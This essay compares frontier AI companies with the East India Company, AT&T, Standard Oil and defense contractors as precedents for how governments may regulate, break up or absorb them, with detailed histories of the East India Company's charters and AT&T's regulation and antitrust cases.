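# Chartered companies, utilities, Standard Oil and defense contractors as precedents for frontier AI firms

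## Four precedents and what each is asked to predict

Writers on AI policy often use four precedents to predict how states will treat the companies that build the most capable AI systems: the trading companies that built much of Europe's overseas empires, the telephone company AT&T, the oil company Standard Oil, and the contractors that make weapons for the US military. In each case a state had to decide how much private power to tolerate, and each time it settled on a different arrangement. Someone who expects AI companies to be treated like AT&T should therefore expect different laws and court cases from someone who has Standard Oil in mind.

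In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the leading AI labs as both indispensable partners for states and powerful geopolitical actors in their own right. He thinks it is still unsettled whether the firms or the state should govern AI.

### The companies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Training, the stage at which a model acquires its abilities from large amounts of data, takes so much computing power that legislators have used computing power to define frontier developers in law. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in the public archive AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting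 any later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Thresholds like these go out of date quickly, and the legislature ordered a yearly review of the definitions, with the first due by January 2027.

The number of such companies depends on who is counting and why. *AI Chip Users* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware, names the five developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The group adds that it started with American firms because it knows them best, and that the leading Chinese labs qualify in principle, since they compete on capability with less hardware. The White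 House count was six, the number of firms that signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump in September 2026, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists the executives at the meeting, who came from the parent companies of Epoch AI's five and from Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips.

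A reasonable working list of frontier AI firms for the end of 2026 is five American companies and a few Chinese ones. The Chinese firms are much smaller businesses. In Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the six largest of them together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

The American firms are very large. Press.pl's *OpenAI*, a Polish trade report, gives the company's own figure of about 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT each week. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026), though a monthly count is easier to reach than a weekly one. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI took in $10 billion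 that quarter and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion, more than any previous IPO. The shares closed that day at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) gives a lower valuation, which fits the $83 offer price. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) uses the same closing price of about $97, so its lower figure must come from counting about 13 billion shares instead of 18 billion. Even at $1.3 trillion, Anthropic is one of the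 most valuable companies in the world.

These companies are less solid than their valuations suggest. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and, as Nolan reports, has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. AT&T owned its wires and Standard Oil owned its refineries and pipelines, so a government could control either company through assets the company owned, whereas some of the assets a government would want to control at a frontier developer belong to other companies.

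### Four relations between firm and state

A chartered company was a private company to which a state gave legal privileges by charter, often a monopoly on trade with some region and the right to govern or make war there. The usual example is the English East India Company, founded in 1600, which came to rule much of India with its own army until the British Crown took over its territories in 1858. In this arrangement, the state delegates public powers that it cannot, or would rather not, use itself. If AI developers follow this precedent, they will acquire official privileges and public functions, and the state will take these back after some disaster.

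AT&T is the precedent for price regulation. For most of the twentieth century it carried the great majority of American telephone calls, while federal and state regulators supervised its rates. The usual justification was that telephone service was a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Water pipes are the textbook example, because laying a second set under the same street would add a great deal of cost and supply little extra water. A firm can be enormous without being a natural monopoly, since the definition depends on costs. Governments often treat the supplier in such a market as a public utility, which is a business that provides an essential service under special legal duties, usually to serve everyone who asks at regulated prices. If AI developers follow AT&T's path, governments will tolerate their dominance and set up a commission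 to decide what they may charge and whom they must serve.

The US government broke up Standard Oil, which refined about nine-tenths of American oil at its height. It sued under antitrust law, which forbids firms to monopolize a market or to suppress competition by agreements and mergers, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34. This remedy is called divestiture, the separation of a company into independent parts by court order or by agreement. If AI follows this precedent, the government will sue a developer, which will then have to divest part of its business. Google, for instance, might have to separate its AI lab from its search engine or its cloud business.

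Defense contractors such as Lockheed Martin are the precedent for control through procurement. The state governs them mainly as a customer, through specifications, audits, security rules and the threat of taking its business elsewhere. It does not set a public tariff for their products or routinely break them up. Economists call a market with a single dominant buyer a monopsony. Such a buyer can dictate terms, but its power over a firm depends on how much of the firm's revenue it supplies. If AI firms followed this precedent, the state would control AI through contracts, and Congress might never need to pass a law about AI as such.

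The four precedents can overlap in one company's history. AT&T spent decades as a regulated monopoly and then, like Standard Oil, was broken up, in 1984. The British state regulated the East India Company more and more tightly while still delegating power to it. The precedents are therefore better understood as accounts of which relation dominates, and in what order the others appear, than as categories a company has to fit.

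### Predicting, recommending and warning

People who cite one of these companies in an argument about AI may be predicting what a state will do, recommending what it should do, or warning of something it should prevent.

The East India Company is a precedent in the sense of a warning. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay in international law, compares the power of today's technology giants with the company's position in the early nineteenth century, when, according to the essay, it controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The essay concedes that the modern firms have no economic or military power on that scale, but judges their cultural and political influence to be arguably greater. The warning can be a good one even if no AI company ever governs a province, since it is meant to prevent something of that kind.

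Used as a prediction, the same comparison implies much more. Governments would have to grant AI developers formal privileges, use the developers to exercise power abroad, and eventually take over their work. If years pass and no government does any of this, the prediction has failed. The comparison can also be used as a recommendation. From the late eighteenth century, Parliament renewed the East India Company's charter for about twenty years at a time and attached new conditions at each renewal, and someone could argue that AI developers should hold licenses on similar terms. The fact that no government has adopted this proposal would not count against it.

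*Silicon Sovereigns* also offers public utilities, from water and sanitation to the electricity grid, as examples of technology that governments managed to spread for wide benefit. But it describes government lawyers as hopelessly outgunned when they try to apply existing law, including antitrust law, to technology companies. A reader who accepts both points can consistently want utility regulation for AI and doubt that it will come soon.

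Only predictions can be checked against what governments did in 2025 and 2026, but predictions drawn from famous cases can mislead. Standard Oil is famous largely because the government broke it up. Many other powerful companies rose and disappeared without dramatic government action, and people rarely cite them as precedents. A forecaster who looks only at the four well-known cases will probably overestimate how much and how decisively governments will intervene.

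### Five questions for every case

It is more useful to compare the circumstances in which each state acted, because a resemblance in size or fame is not enough to support a prediction. Five questions help identify those circumstances.

The precedents differ in where the firm's power came from. The East India Company owed its trading monopoly to a charter, which the state could refuse to renew. Standard Oil built its position in the market, so the government had to prove in court that the company had broken the law. Frontier developers look more like Standard Oil in this respect. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The figures measure different things in different years, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

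*What did the state need from it?* Before punishing a company it depends on, a government has to weigh the harm to itself. Dependence can also strengthen both sides, because the firm gains protection and the state gains a capability. Singh and Reuel (2025) therefore object in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* to treating states and AI companies simply as rivals for a fixed stock of power. They instead propose four modes, in which dealings between states and companies enhance or erode power, and apply them to cases from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia. Their framework sorts cases more than it predicts when a state will move from one mode to another, so it helps more with this question than with the ones about timing.

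*Which legal powers did the state have?* Officials act fastest with powers they already have. Without the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which Congress passed in 1890, the federal government could not have brought the kind of case it did against Standard Oil. A prediction that requires a new statute and a new agency should have a longer time limit than one that requires an official to sign an order. Election results are also more likely to affect it.

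Governments can hold a power over companies for years before using it. The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, sixteen years after the Sherman Act was passed. Wars, financial rescues, scandals and complaints from competitors have all moved governments to act against companies they had long left alone. A precedent is of little use for forecasting unless it includes some idea of what triggers government action, because otherwise its defenders can always say that the time has not come yet.

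The Crown took over the East India Company's government of India, AT&T and Standard Oil were both broken up, and the Pentagon's relation with its large contractors continues. Because different precedents can end the same way, the outcome alone is weak evidence for any one of them. If a court broke up an AI company in the 2030s, the breakup would fit both the AT&T and Standard Oil comparisons. Deciding between them would require checking whether a regulator had been setting the company's prices in the years before the breakup.

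## The East India Company and the chartered-company comparison

For more than two centuries, the East India Company needed the law to keep competitors out of its trade and British governments needed money, so the two sides repeatedly renegotiated their exchange. This bargaining is a better source of predictions about AI developers than the Company's army or downfall, which people usually have in mind when they make the comparison.

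### Bargains with the state, 1600 to 1858

Elizabeth I granted the East India Company its first charter on December 31, 1600. It gave the Company's merchants a fifteen-year monopoly on English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope, which the Crown could cancel on two years' notice if the trade proved bad for the country. England was reacting partly to the Dutch, who threatened to monopolize the spice trade, as Marcuzzi and Terzi explain in *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). The charter cost the queen almost nothing, and the merchants carried the risk. The Company gained some of its best-known powers later, including the authority to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, which Charles II granted in 1661.

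By the end of the seventeenth century, merchants were lending the government money in return for the right to trade with India. In 1698 a group of merchants competing with the East India Company won that right by lending £2 million at 8 percent interest. When the two companies merged a decade later, the united company lent another £1.2 million for no additional interest.

In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the Company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, a huge income that the British state had not given it. The Company's army had beaten him and his allies the year before. Shareholders and ministers both expected a fortune. The prime minister, Lord Chatham, wanted Parliament to establish the state's right to the new territory, but several of his colleagues preferred a deal. Under a law of 1767 the Company paid the Treasury £400,000 a year, when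 total public revenue was around £10 million. In return it kept the Bengal revenues, and Parliament left the question of ownership open.

The expected fortune did not arrive. Between 1765 and 1773 the Company's annual expenses rose from £700,000 to £1.7 million, and in 1769 and 1770 a famine killed a large part of Bengal's population. The directors raised the dividend anyway. In June 1772 a London banking house failed, credit became scarce across much of Europe, and the Company could no longer borrow enough to pay its bills. The Bank of England lent it less than it asked for, so in August the directors turned to the government. The House of Commons had already set up a committee in April to investigate the Company's conduct in India, and in November it appointed a second to examine the accounts.

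Parliament rescued the Company in 1773 and attached conditions. It lent £1.4 million, suspended the annual payment and let the Company ship tea to the American colonies on favorable terms, which led to the Boston Tea Party that December. In return, Parliament capped the dividend at 6 percent until the Company repaid the loan. Under that year's Regulating Act, the directors had to show ministers their correspondence from India, and Parliament named the first governor-general of Bengal and his four councillors. This arrangement was poorly designed because the governor-general had only one vote in five, and three of the councillors outvoted him for nearly two years, until one of them died.

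Wars in India soon ran up new debts, and by 1783 the Company needed relief again. The ministry of Charles James Fox and Lord North proposed to replace the directors with commissioners chosen by Parliament. The Company replied that its territories were its own property, though Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that the state had spent enormous sums protecting them. The bill passed the Commons, but George III turned the Lords against it, and the ministry fell. William Pitt the Younger then negotiated a milder law with the Company. His India Act of 1784 created the Board of Control, whose six privy counsellors could read and alter the directors' orders on war, revenue and administration. The directors kept their trade and most of their power to hand out lucrative posts in India. Parliament also cut the duty on tea, the Company's most important product, from 119 percent to 12.5 percent.

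After that, Parliament mostly waited until the charter was due to expire before making changes. In 1813 it let the Company keep ruling India and monopolizing the China trade for another twenty years, but opened trade with India to other merchants. Merchants in Liverpool, Glasgow and other ports had campaigned for this, and Napoleon's blockade strengthened their case by shutting them out of European markets. In 1833 Parliament opened the China trade as well and made the Company stop trading altogether. As compensation, the Company governed India for another twenty years on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5 percent, paid from Indian taxes.

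Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied in May 1857, and the revolt spread across northern India. The next year Parliament transferred the Company's territories, army and administration to the Crown. Shareholders kept receiving their dividend until 1874, when the government redeemed their stock and the Company ceased to exist.

Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude from the history of the chartered companies that states tended to intervene only when the consequences of doing nothing had become hard to ignore. This is right about 1773, 1784 and 1858, but less convincing about 1813 and 1833, when Parliament faced no emergency like that of 1772. In both years the charter was about to expire, and the people who wanted a share of the trade had known the date for twenty years. AI developers have no charter that expires, so their critics have no date to organize around. Marcuzzi and Terzi suggest that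 government contracts could partly substitute for an expiring charter in the case of space companies, since a large customer can set new conditions each time it buys.

### Company-states and AI developers

Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, side with newer historians who think the East India Company was both a business and a government all along. Older histories tended to divide its life into a trading phase and an imperial phase. Phillips and Sharman define a company-state as a hybrid that combined the private shareholders and profit motive of a corporation with powers that now belong to sovereign states, such as waging war, conducting diplomacy, collecting taxes and punishing criminals. It held these powers and a trade monopoly by charter. Company-states were more than proxies for their governments, and their agents overseas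 often acted with great autonomy.

Frontier AI developers easily meet the corporate half of this definition. They have private investors, operate in many countries and raise money for projects that may not pay off for years. Phillips and Sharman call such money "patient" capital, and they see the ability to raise it as one of the main reasons company-states did better than looser groups of merchants.

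AI developers lack almost all of the Company's sovereign powers. No developer has the sole legal right to sell AI models in the United States. Developers cannot tax anyone, and unless they go to court or the police, the most they can do to a user who breaks their rules is close the account. They negotiate with foreign governments, but over contracts and investments. They supply armed forces but do not command any. Ehrlich and Venkat, in *Joshua Ehrlich on the East India Company, Big Tech*, discuss a softer resemblance: technology giants have moved into science and education, which many people regard as the business of states. The Company also supported learning, but such patronage falls well short of sovereignty.

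I would be a mistake to stop at the definition, because Phillips and Sharman also explain why company-states existed at all.

Rulers in the seventeenth century could not afford to project power across oceans and had no good way to supervise officials who were months away by ship. Handing the job to a company eased both problems. From the late eighteenth century, states built professional administrations that could govern at a distance, and they no longer needed the companies to do it. Meanwhile, the companies' spending on war and government outgrew their profits. The Dutch East India Company went bankrupt, the British government bought out the Hudson's Bay Company's right to rule, and the East India Company went through what Phillips and Sharman call "creeping nationalization".

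The US government is in a similar position to those early rulers in one respect. It does not build frontier models itself, and the gap Segal describes between public and private investment suggests it will not do so soon. On Phillips and Sharman's account, this dependence should protect the developers until the state can manage without them. But AI developers lack the distance that gave the Company much of its freedom. The Company's armies were half a year's sail from London, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, within easy reach of American courts and officials.

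### How writers use the comparison now

The historian William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, made the best-known recent version of the comparison in a *New York Times* essay on August 28, 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Destruction of East India Company Gives US Lawmakers a Blueprint*, he writes that the Company had thoroughly penetrated Parliament, where about 40 percent of members owned its shares and around one in 20 sat on its board. After the rebellion of 1857, the government feared that the Company's greed would lose Britain its most valuable colony, so it disbanded the Company's navy, transferred its army to the Crown and nationalized its possessions. Dalrymple concludes that "states can master corporations", even ones with armies. He thinks governments still have the means to take apart entrenched corporate power and urges them to have the courage to do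 so.

The fight of 1783 is a better test than the takeover of 1858 of whether a legislature can control a rich and well-connected company. In that fight, the ambitious bill failed and a compromise passed. By 1858 the Company had not traded for more than two decades, and the Board of Control had supervised its government of India since 1784, so Parliament was taking over an organization that already worked largely under its direction. Dalrymple is right that the state won in the end, but it took 85 years from the first serious law.

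Marcuzzi and Terzi are more interested in why governments wait. They study SpaceX, which in 2025 launched close to 80 percent of the mass the world put into orbit and 94 percent of the mass America did. They argue that a government in a race with a foreign rival has little reason to restrain the company that is winning the race for it, so it becomes more dependent on that company every year. They mention a June 2025 quarrel in which President Trump threatened SpaceX's contracts and the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the capsule that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station.

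They think the same forces may apply to AI, and both industries are in a race with China. SpaceX is also one of the parent companies in Epoch AI's list of frontier developers. But no AI developer dominates its market as SpaceX dominates the launch market. With five American developers to choose from, a government can punish one and buy from another, whereas the British government had no other company to run its Indian empire. The argument for forbearance therefore applies more strongly to the American industry as a whole than to any single company.

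Some uses of the comparison are looser. In an argument summarized by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), Allison Stanger, an associate of the center, likens the Company's gradual colonization of India to the rapid spread of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, through American public life. She warns of permanent subordination to "unelected digital sovereigns". But DOGE was part of the government, and its authority came from the president, who could withdraw it at any time, so the example is of little use for making predictions about companies.

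### No charter, army or territory

One objection to the comparison is that AI developers have no charter, army or territory, without which the Company would have been just a large importer of tea and textiles. Dalrymple concedes that they have no armies, but replies that technology companies are becoming more involved in the military. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned executives from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit, which he thinks puts them ahead of their eighteenth-century counterparts in one way. This seems doubtful, because reserve officers take orders from the Army, whereas the Company commanded its own officers.

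A stronger reply is that dependence on a service can give a company the control that once required soldiers. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, makes this case for countries that import AI. It describes AI developers as private companies whose systems reach countries that cannot audit them, build their own or refuse them. As these countries come to rely on the systems, the paper argues, developers gain the power to set norms, and the countries then lose "cognitive sovereignty". Suppose a health ministry builds its advice line on an American model. After a few years its software and staff depend on that model, and the developer's decisions about what the model will discuss, and which languages it works well in, have in effect become ministry policy. The loss of cognitive sovereignty is harder to define, and it is not clear what observation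 would show that a country had reached that stage.

The paper's remedies are fairer access to computing power, mandatory transparency about how models behave, and guarantees that customers can switch suppliers. Rich countries have the same problem. The United Arab Emirates is spending $20 billion on a data center project with OpenAI. Its backers present the project as a sovereign capability, but the investor Benaich points out in *‘Sovereign AI’ is political branding* (2025) that it relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

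This kind of dependence gives a company real power, but less than the East India Company had. In Bengal, the East India Company could collect land revenue from farmers who had never bought anything from it. An AI developer can raise its prices, change its product or cut a customer off, but the customer can then move to a competitor or to an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Moving may be slow and expensive, so the proposed exit guarantees are the most practical of the paper's remedies.

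The political scientist Bremmer, in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, thinks technology giants differ from the East India Company because they control a digital space they created, while older companies worked in physical space and through governments. But he also observes that their servers, data centers, money and staff are all in some state's territory and subject to its laws. This has become more important for frontier AI, because training needs enormous data centers that nobody can hide or quickly move.

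The argument from dependence also concerns a different relationship from the one Parliament kept renegotiating. *The Invisible Charter* compares AI-importing countries with India, which the Company ruled. The United States is in the position of Britain, the Company's home state, which could rewrite its charter. A country like Kenya might lose control over important services to an American developer while the US government tightened its control over the same company. That is roughly what happened in the eighteenth century, when the Company became less independent of the British government as its power in India grew.

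### What the comparison predicts

For the home governments of AI developers, the Company's history supports four predictions.

One prediction of the chartered-company comparison is that a government will grant some AI developers legal privileges that their competitors cannot get, in return for money or service. A law that shielded a few licensed developers from lawsuits in exchange for a share of their revenue would fit this prediction, but an ordinary contract open to any bidder would not.

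If the comparison holds, formal inquiries into AI firms should follow a financial crisis or a scandal, and any rescue should come with conditions. In 1772 the Commons began examining the Company's accounts within a few months of its request for a loan. A funding crisis at an AI developer is plausible, given how much Anthropic has committed to spend. If legislators opened an inquiry only because a new party had taken control of Congress, it would support the comparison less strongly.

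Control should also tighten in stages. British ministers gained the right to read the Company's letters in 1773 and the right to change its orders in 1784, but they took over its rule of India only in 1858. For AI, the equivalent would be disclosure rules, followed some years later by government power to block decisions such as the release of a new model. A government that went straight to blocking releases, or loosened its rules after a scandal, would count against the prediction.

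The final prediction is absorption, in which the state takes over the developers' work and compensates their shareholders. Today's nationalization proposals would bring this forward by decades. The British state took 85 years after the Regulating Act, so the absence of a takeover by the end of 2026 is very little evidence against this prediction. Phillips and Sharman's account suggests that an early sign would be a government acquiring its own computing centers and enough researchers to train frontier models without the companies, since it would need both before it could absorb their work.

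## AT&T as a regulated monopoly, 1907 to 1984

AT&T had to persuade the American government to tolerate a monopoly it was still assembling, whereas the East India Company started with one granted by the Crown. AT&T's main offer was to accept regulation. It made similar bargains several times over the next seventy years, and until 1982 it usually gained more than it gave up.

### A monopoly in exchange for regulation

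Alexander Graham Bell's patents kept competitors out of the telephone business until they began to expire in 1893. Thousands of companies then entered, many in small towns that had never had a telephone. AT&T's market share fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907, while the number of telephones rose from about 270,000 to six million, according to a speech by a commissioner of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies (Pai, 2013, *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*). AT&T's return on investment, which had reached 46 percent under the patents, dropped to 8 percent.

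Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted a single national telephone system. At the time, people could usually call only customers of their own telephone company, so some businesses paid for two telephones. Vail bought competing companies, and in 1909 AT&T acquired about 30 percent of Western Union, the country's main telegraph company. He also welcomed public regulation, which surprised financiers. If regulation replaced competition, AT&T would remain as the regulated monopoly. Vail argued in AT&T's 1910 annual report, quoted by Mises Wire, that aggressive competition and public control "are inconsistent with each other". A newspaper article of the period, *For Public Control*, reports that he told shareholders regulation "ought to stay".

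The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against AT&T in 1913, while Congress was considering whether to nationalize the long-distance network. That December, AT&T vice president Nathan Kingsbury settled the case with a short letter that became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, AT&T promised to sell its Western Union shares, to let independent telephone companies connect to its long-distance lines, and not to buy competitors if the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator at the time, objected. (Pai describes this last promise as unconditional.) In return, AT&T kept its local companies, long-distance network and factories. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson told his attorney general that the company's offer was "very gratifying".

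The limit on acquisitions soon weakened. History of Computer Communications' *Monopoly Asserted* reports that the attorney general decided in 1914 that competing local exchanges could merge, even if one of them belonged to AT&T. From 1917 AT&T could buy a competitor as long as it sold an equal number of telephones to other independents. The companies traded territories until few towns had two networks. Pai concludes that the settlement protected competitors rather than competition, and calls it a case of regulatory capture, in which a company gets its regulator to serve its interests. A more favorable account, *100th anniversary of the kingsbury commitment*, treats it as an early federal rule on connecting networks. Both accounts are partly right, since the independents' customers could now make long-distance calls, but the independents lost most of their reason to build a second national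 network.

The government took over the telephone system for only a year. Congress authorized the takeover in July 1918, during the First World War, and Wilson put the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, in charge of all the country's telephone and telegraph systems. Burleson had wanted this since well before the war. The terms were easy on AT&T. The government took responsibility for the company's debt and kept up its usual dividend, according to Cybertelecom's *Woodrow Wilson Nationalizes All Telephone and Telegraph Networks* (2016). Burleson also introduced a charge for connecting new customers, which AT&T had sought for years and which would otherwise have needed state regulators' approval, according to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems*. Long-distance rates rose by about 20 percent. The public turned against the arrangement, and the owners got their systems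 back on August 1, 1919, according to Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office, America Tried That*. AT&T's prices were higher when the takeover ended than when it began.

### How regulators set the price

The Communications Act of 1934 gave the bargain a lasting legal form. It moved federal supervision of telephone companies to the new FCC, while state commissions continued to supervise local rates. AT&T had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request, publish its charges and keep them "just and reasonable". In return, nobody could build a new interstate line without the FCC's permission, which made it hard for competitors to enter the market.

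Regulators usually decided what was reasonable by rate-of-return regulation, which lets a utility recover its costs plus a set percentage on its invested capital:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (capital base × permitted return)

Suppose a telephone company spends $600 million a year on wages, taxes, repairs and depreciation. Its wires, exchanges and buildings are worth $1 billion after depreciation, and the regulator permits an 8 percent return on that capital base. The company may then collect $680 million a year, which covers its $600 million in expenses and an $80 million return. With four million customers, that is $170 each per year, or a little over $14 a month.

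If the company spends $20 million more on wages, its allowed revenue rises by $20 million and its profit stays at $80 million. If it instead adds $100 million of equipment, its permitted profit rises to $88 million. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed in *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962) that a company has a reason to use more capital than the job needs when its permitted return is higher than what investors require.

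Suppose the regulator lets the company earn 8 percent on its investment, though investors would accept 6 percent. The company can connect calls in a city by hiring operators for $10 million a year or by installing $100 million of automatic equipment. The equipment costs $11 million a year, made up of $5 million in upkeep and depreciation and the $6 million that investors require. Operators are $1 million cheaper, but the company earns nothing extra on their wages. For the equipment, it can charge customers $13 million a year, which covers the $5 million in costs and an $8 million return, so it chooses the equipment. Customers pay $3 million more than they would for operators, of which $2 million is extra profit and $1 million is waste.

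In the general version, a firm chooses labor L at wage w and capital K at a true cost of r per dollar. The regulator requires that revenue minus wL be no more than sK, where s is the permitted return. If s is above r and the limit binds, the firm acts as though a dollar of capital cost it only

r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ)

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the limit affects profit. Because this figure is below r, the firm goes on adding capital after it has stopped being worth its true cost. The reason to overinvest disappears if the regulator sets s equal to r, but nobody can observe r directly, and a regulator who sets s too low will find that investors stop supplying money. In practice regulators can also refuse to count wasteful equipment. And because prices stay fixed between reviews, a company that cuts its costs can keep the savings for a while. Economists who looked for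 overinvestment at electric utilities got mixed results.

AT&T could also benefit from high equipment prices, because its local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, a manufacturer it owned. A high price for a switchboard increased Western Electric's profit and the local company's capital base. The FCC admitted in the early 1970s that it could not regulate Western Electric's prices effectively, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

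*AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Boiling, 1983) describes a related trick that AT&T's competitors accused it of using. A company with both regulated and unregulated businesses can record the unregulated business's costs in the regulated one's books. If it moves $10 million this way, telephone customers pay the $10 million through higher rates. Competition keeps the price in the unregulated market the same, so the company earns $10 million more. The competitors had an obvious interest in making this argument, but the official who decided what would happen to AT&T later accepted it.

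### The Pentagon helps AT&T settle

In January 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, which by then made over 90 percent of the country's telephone equipment. The department also wanted to split Western Electric into three competing firms.

By this time the armed forces depended on AT&T. Its research arm, Bell Laboratories, had helped develop Allied radar in the Second World War and had worked on about a thousand military projects, from tank radios to machines for scrambling secret messages. After the war the company ran Sandia National Laboratories, one of the main centers for developing nuclear weapons. It also built missiles and was about to receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerized air defense network, according to History of Computer Communications.

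In February 1952 the head of AT&T's Bell Laboratories met the secretary of defense and asked him to return the favor by helping to suspend the case until the Korean War was over. Harold Greene, the judge in the later case that ended in AT&T's breakup, writes in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983) that the attorney general refused. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, report instead that AT&T got the suspension. Either way, almost nothing happened in court between late 1951 and the spring of 1953.

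The new Eisenhower administration was friendlier to AT&T. According to a memorandum by the company's general counsel, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told him in June 1953 that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". Soon afterward, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a letter, which AT&T had prepared for him, saying that separating Western Electric from AT&T would disrupt critical defense projects and harm the nation's vital interests.

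The two sides settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enforces as an order. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to license its patents and to stay out of every business except regulated communications, which ruled out selling computers. Any American company could use AT&T's existing patents without paying royalties, except for three large electronics firms that already had exchange agreements with AT&T. For later patents, AT&T could charge a reasonable fee. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting, a company that took the free licenses had to license its own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee.

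AT&T had itself proposed patent licensing as a way to end the case. Investors seem to have thought the company was giving up little. Watzinger and colleagues calculate that in early 1954, when word of a settlement would have begun to spread, AT&T's shares rose about 11 percent more than wider market movements would explain. A House subcommittee that investigated the decree called it "devoid of merit" in 1959.

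### What the free patents did

The subcommittee was right about the telephone business, but the decree did a lot of good elsewhere. It opened 7,820 patents, 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. About 58 percent were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Laboratories did so much military work and basic science. Its researchers had invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954.

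Watzinger and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, since an inventor who builds on a patented idea has to cite it even when its use is free. They compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with about 70,000 others published in the same year, in the same technical field and with the same number of citations up to 1949. Citations to the two groups moved closely together from 1949 to 1954, so the comparison group gives a believable picture of what would have happened without the decree. The Bell patents then received more citations than the comparison group from 1955, once companies could expect free licenses, until around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired.

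In the first five years after the decree, citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 percent, compared with only about 6 percent for large, old companies. The researchers estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in 2017 dollars. Citations are a noisy measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. But companies that gained nothing from the decree did not cite Bell patents more often, which makes it less likely that the increase simply reflected growing interest in the field.

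Almost none of the increase was in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about. A start-up could now copy Bell's telephone technology for free but had hardly anyone to sell it to, since AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. This suggests that forcing an AI developer to license its technology would help most in fields where the developer does not control the customers. AI developers do not own the hospitals and banks that buy their models, so licensing might do more for their direct competitors than it did for AT&T's. A company that owned both a leading model and the main channel for selling AI software would be more like AT&T.

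### The breakup

AT&T charged more than cost for long-distance calls and for service to businesses and cities, and used the surplus to keep home and rural telephones cheap. Long-distance competition threatened this subsidy, because a competitor could take the overpriced routes and leave the unprofitable customers to AT&T. In 1969 the FCC let a small company called MCI offer private lines between St. Louis and Chicago. In 1977 a court opened ordinary long-distance service to competition, which was further than the FCC wanted to go. MCI still depended on AT&T's local exchanges to reach its customers, and it complained that AT&T overcharged it for the connection.

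In November 1974 the Justice Department sued again. According to the department's *Complaint*, AT&T served about 82 percent of the country's telephones, and its lines carried some part of more than 90 percent of interstate calls. The department asked the court to separate AT&T from Western Electric and to separate its long-distance business from at least some of its local companies. The reasoning, according to the Congressional Research Service (1984), was that a divided company could not use its monopoly revenue to subsidize services in competitive markets, or use its control of the network to keep competitors out.

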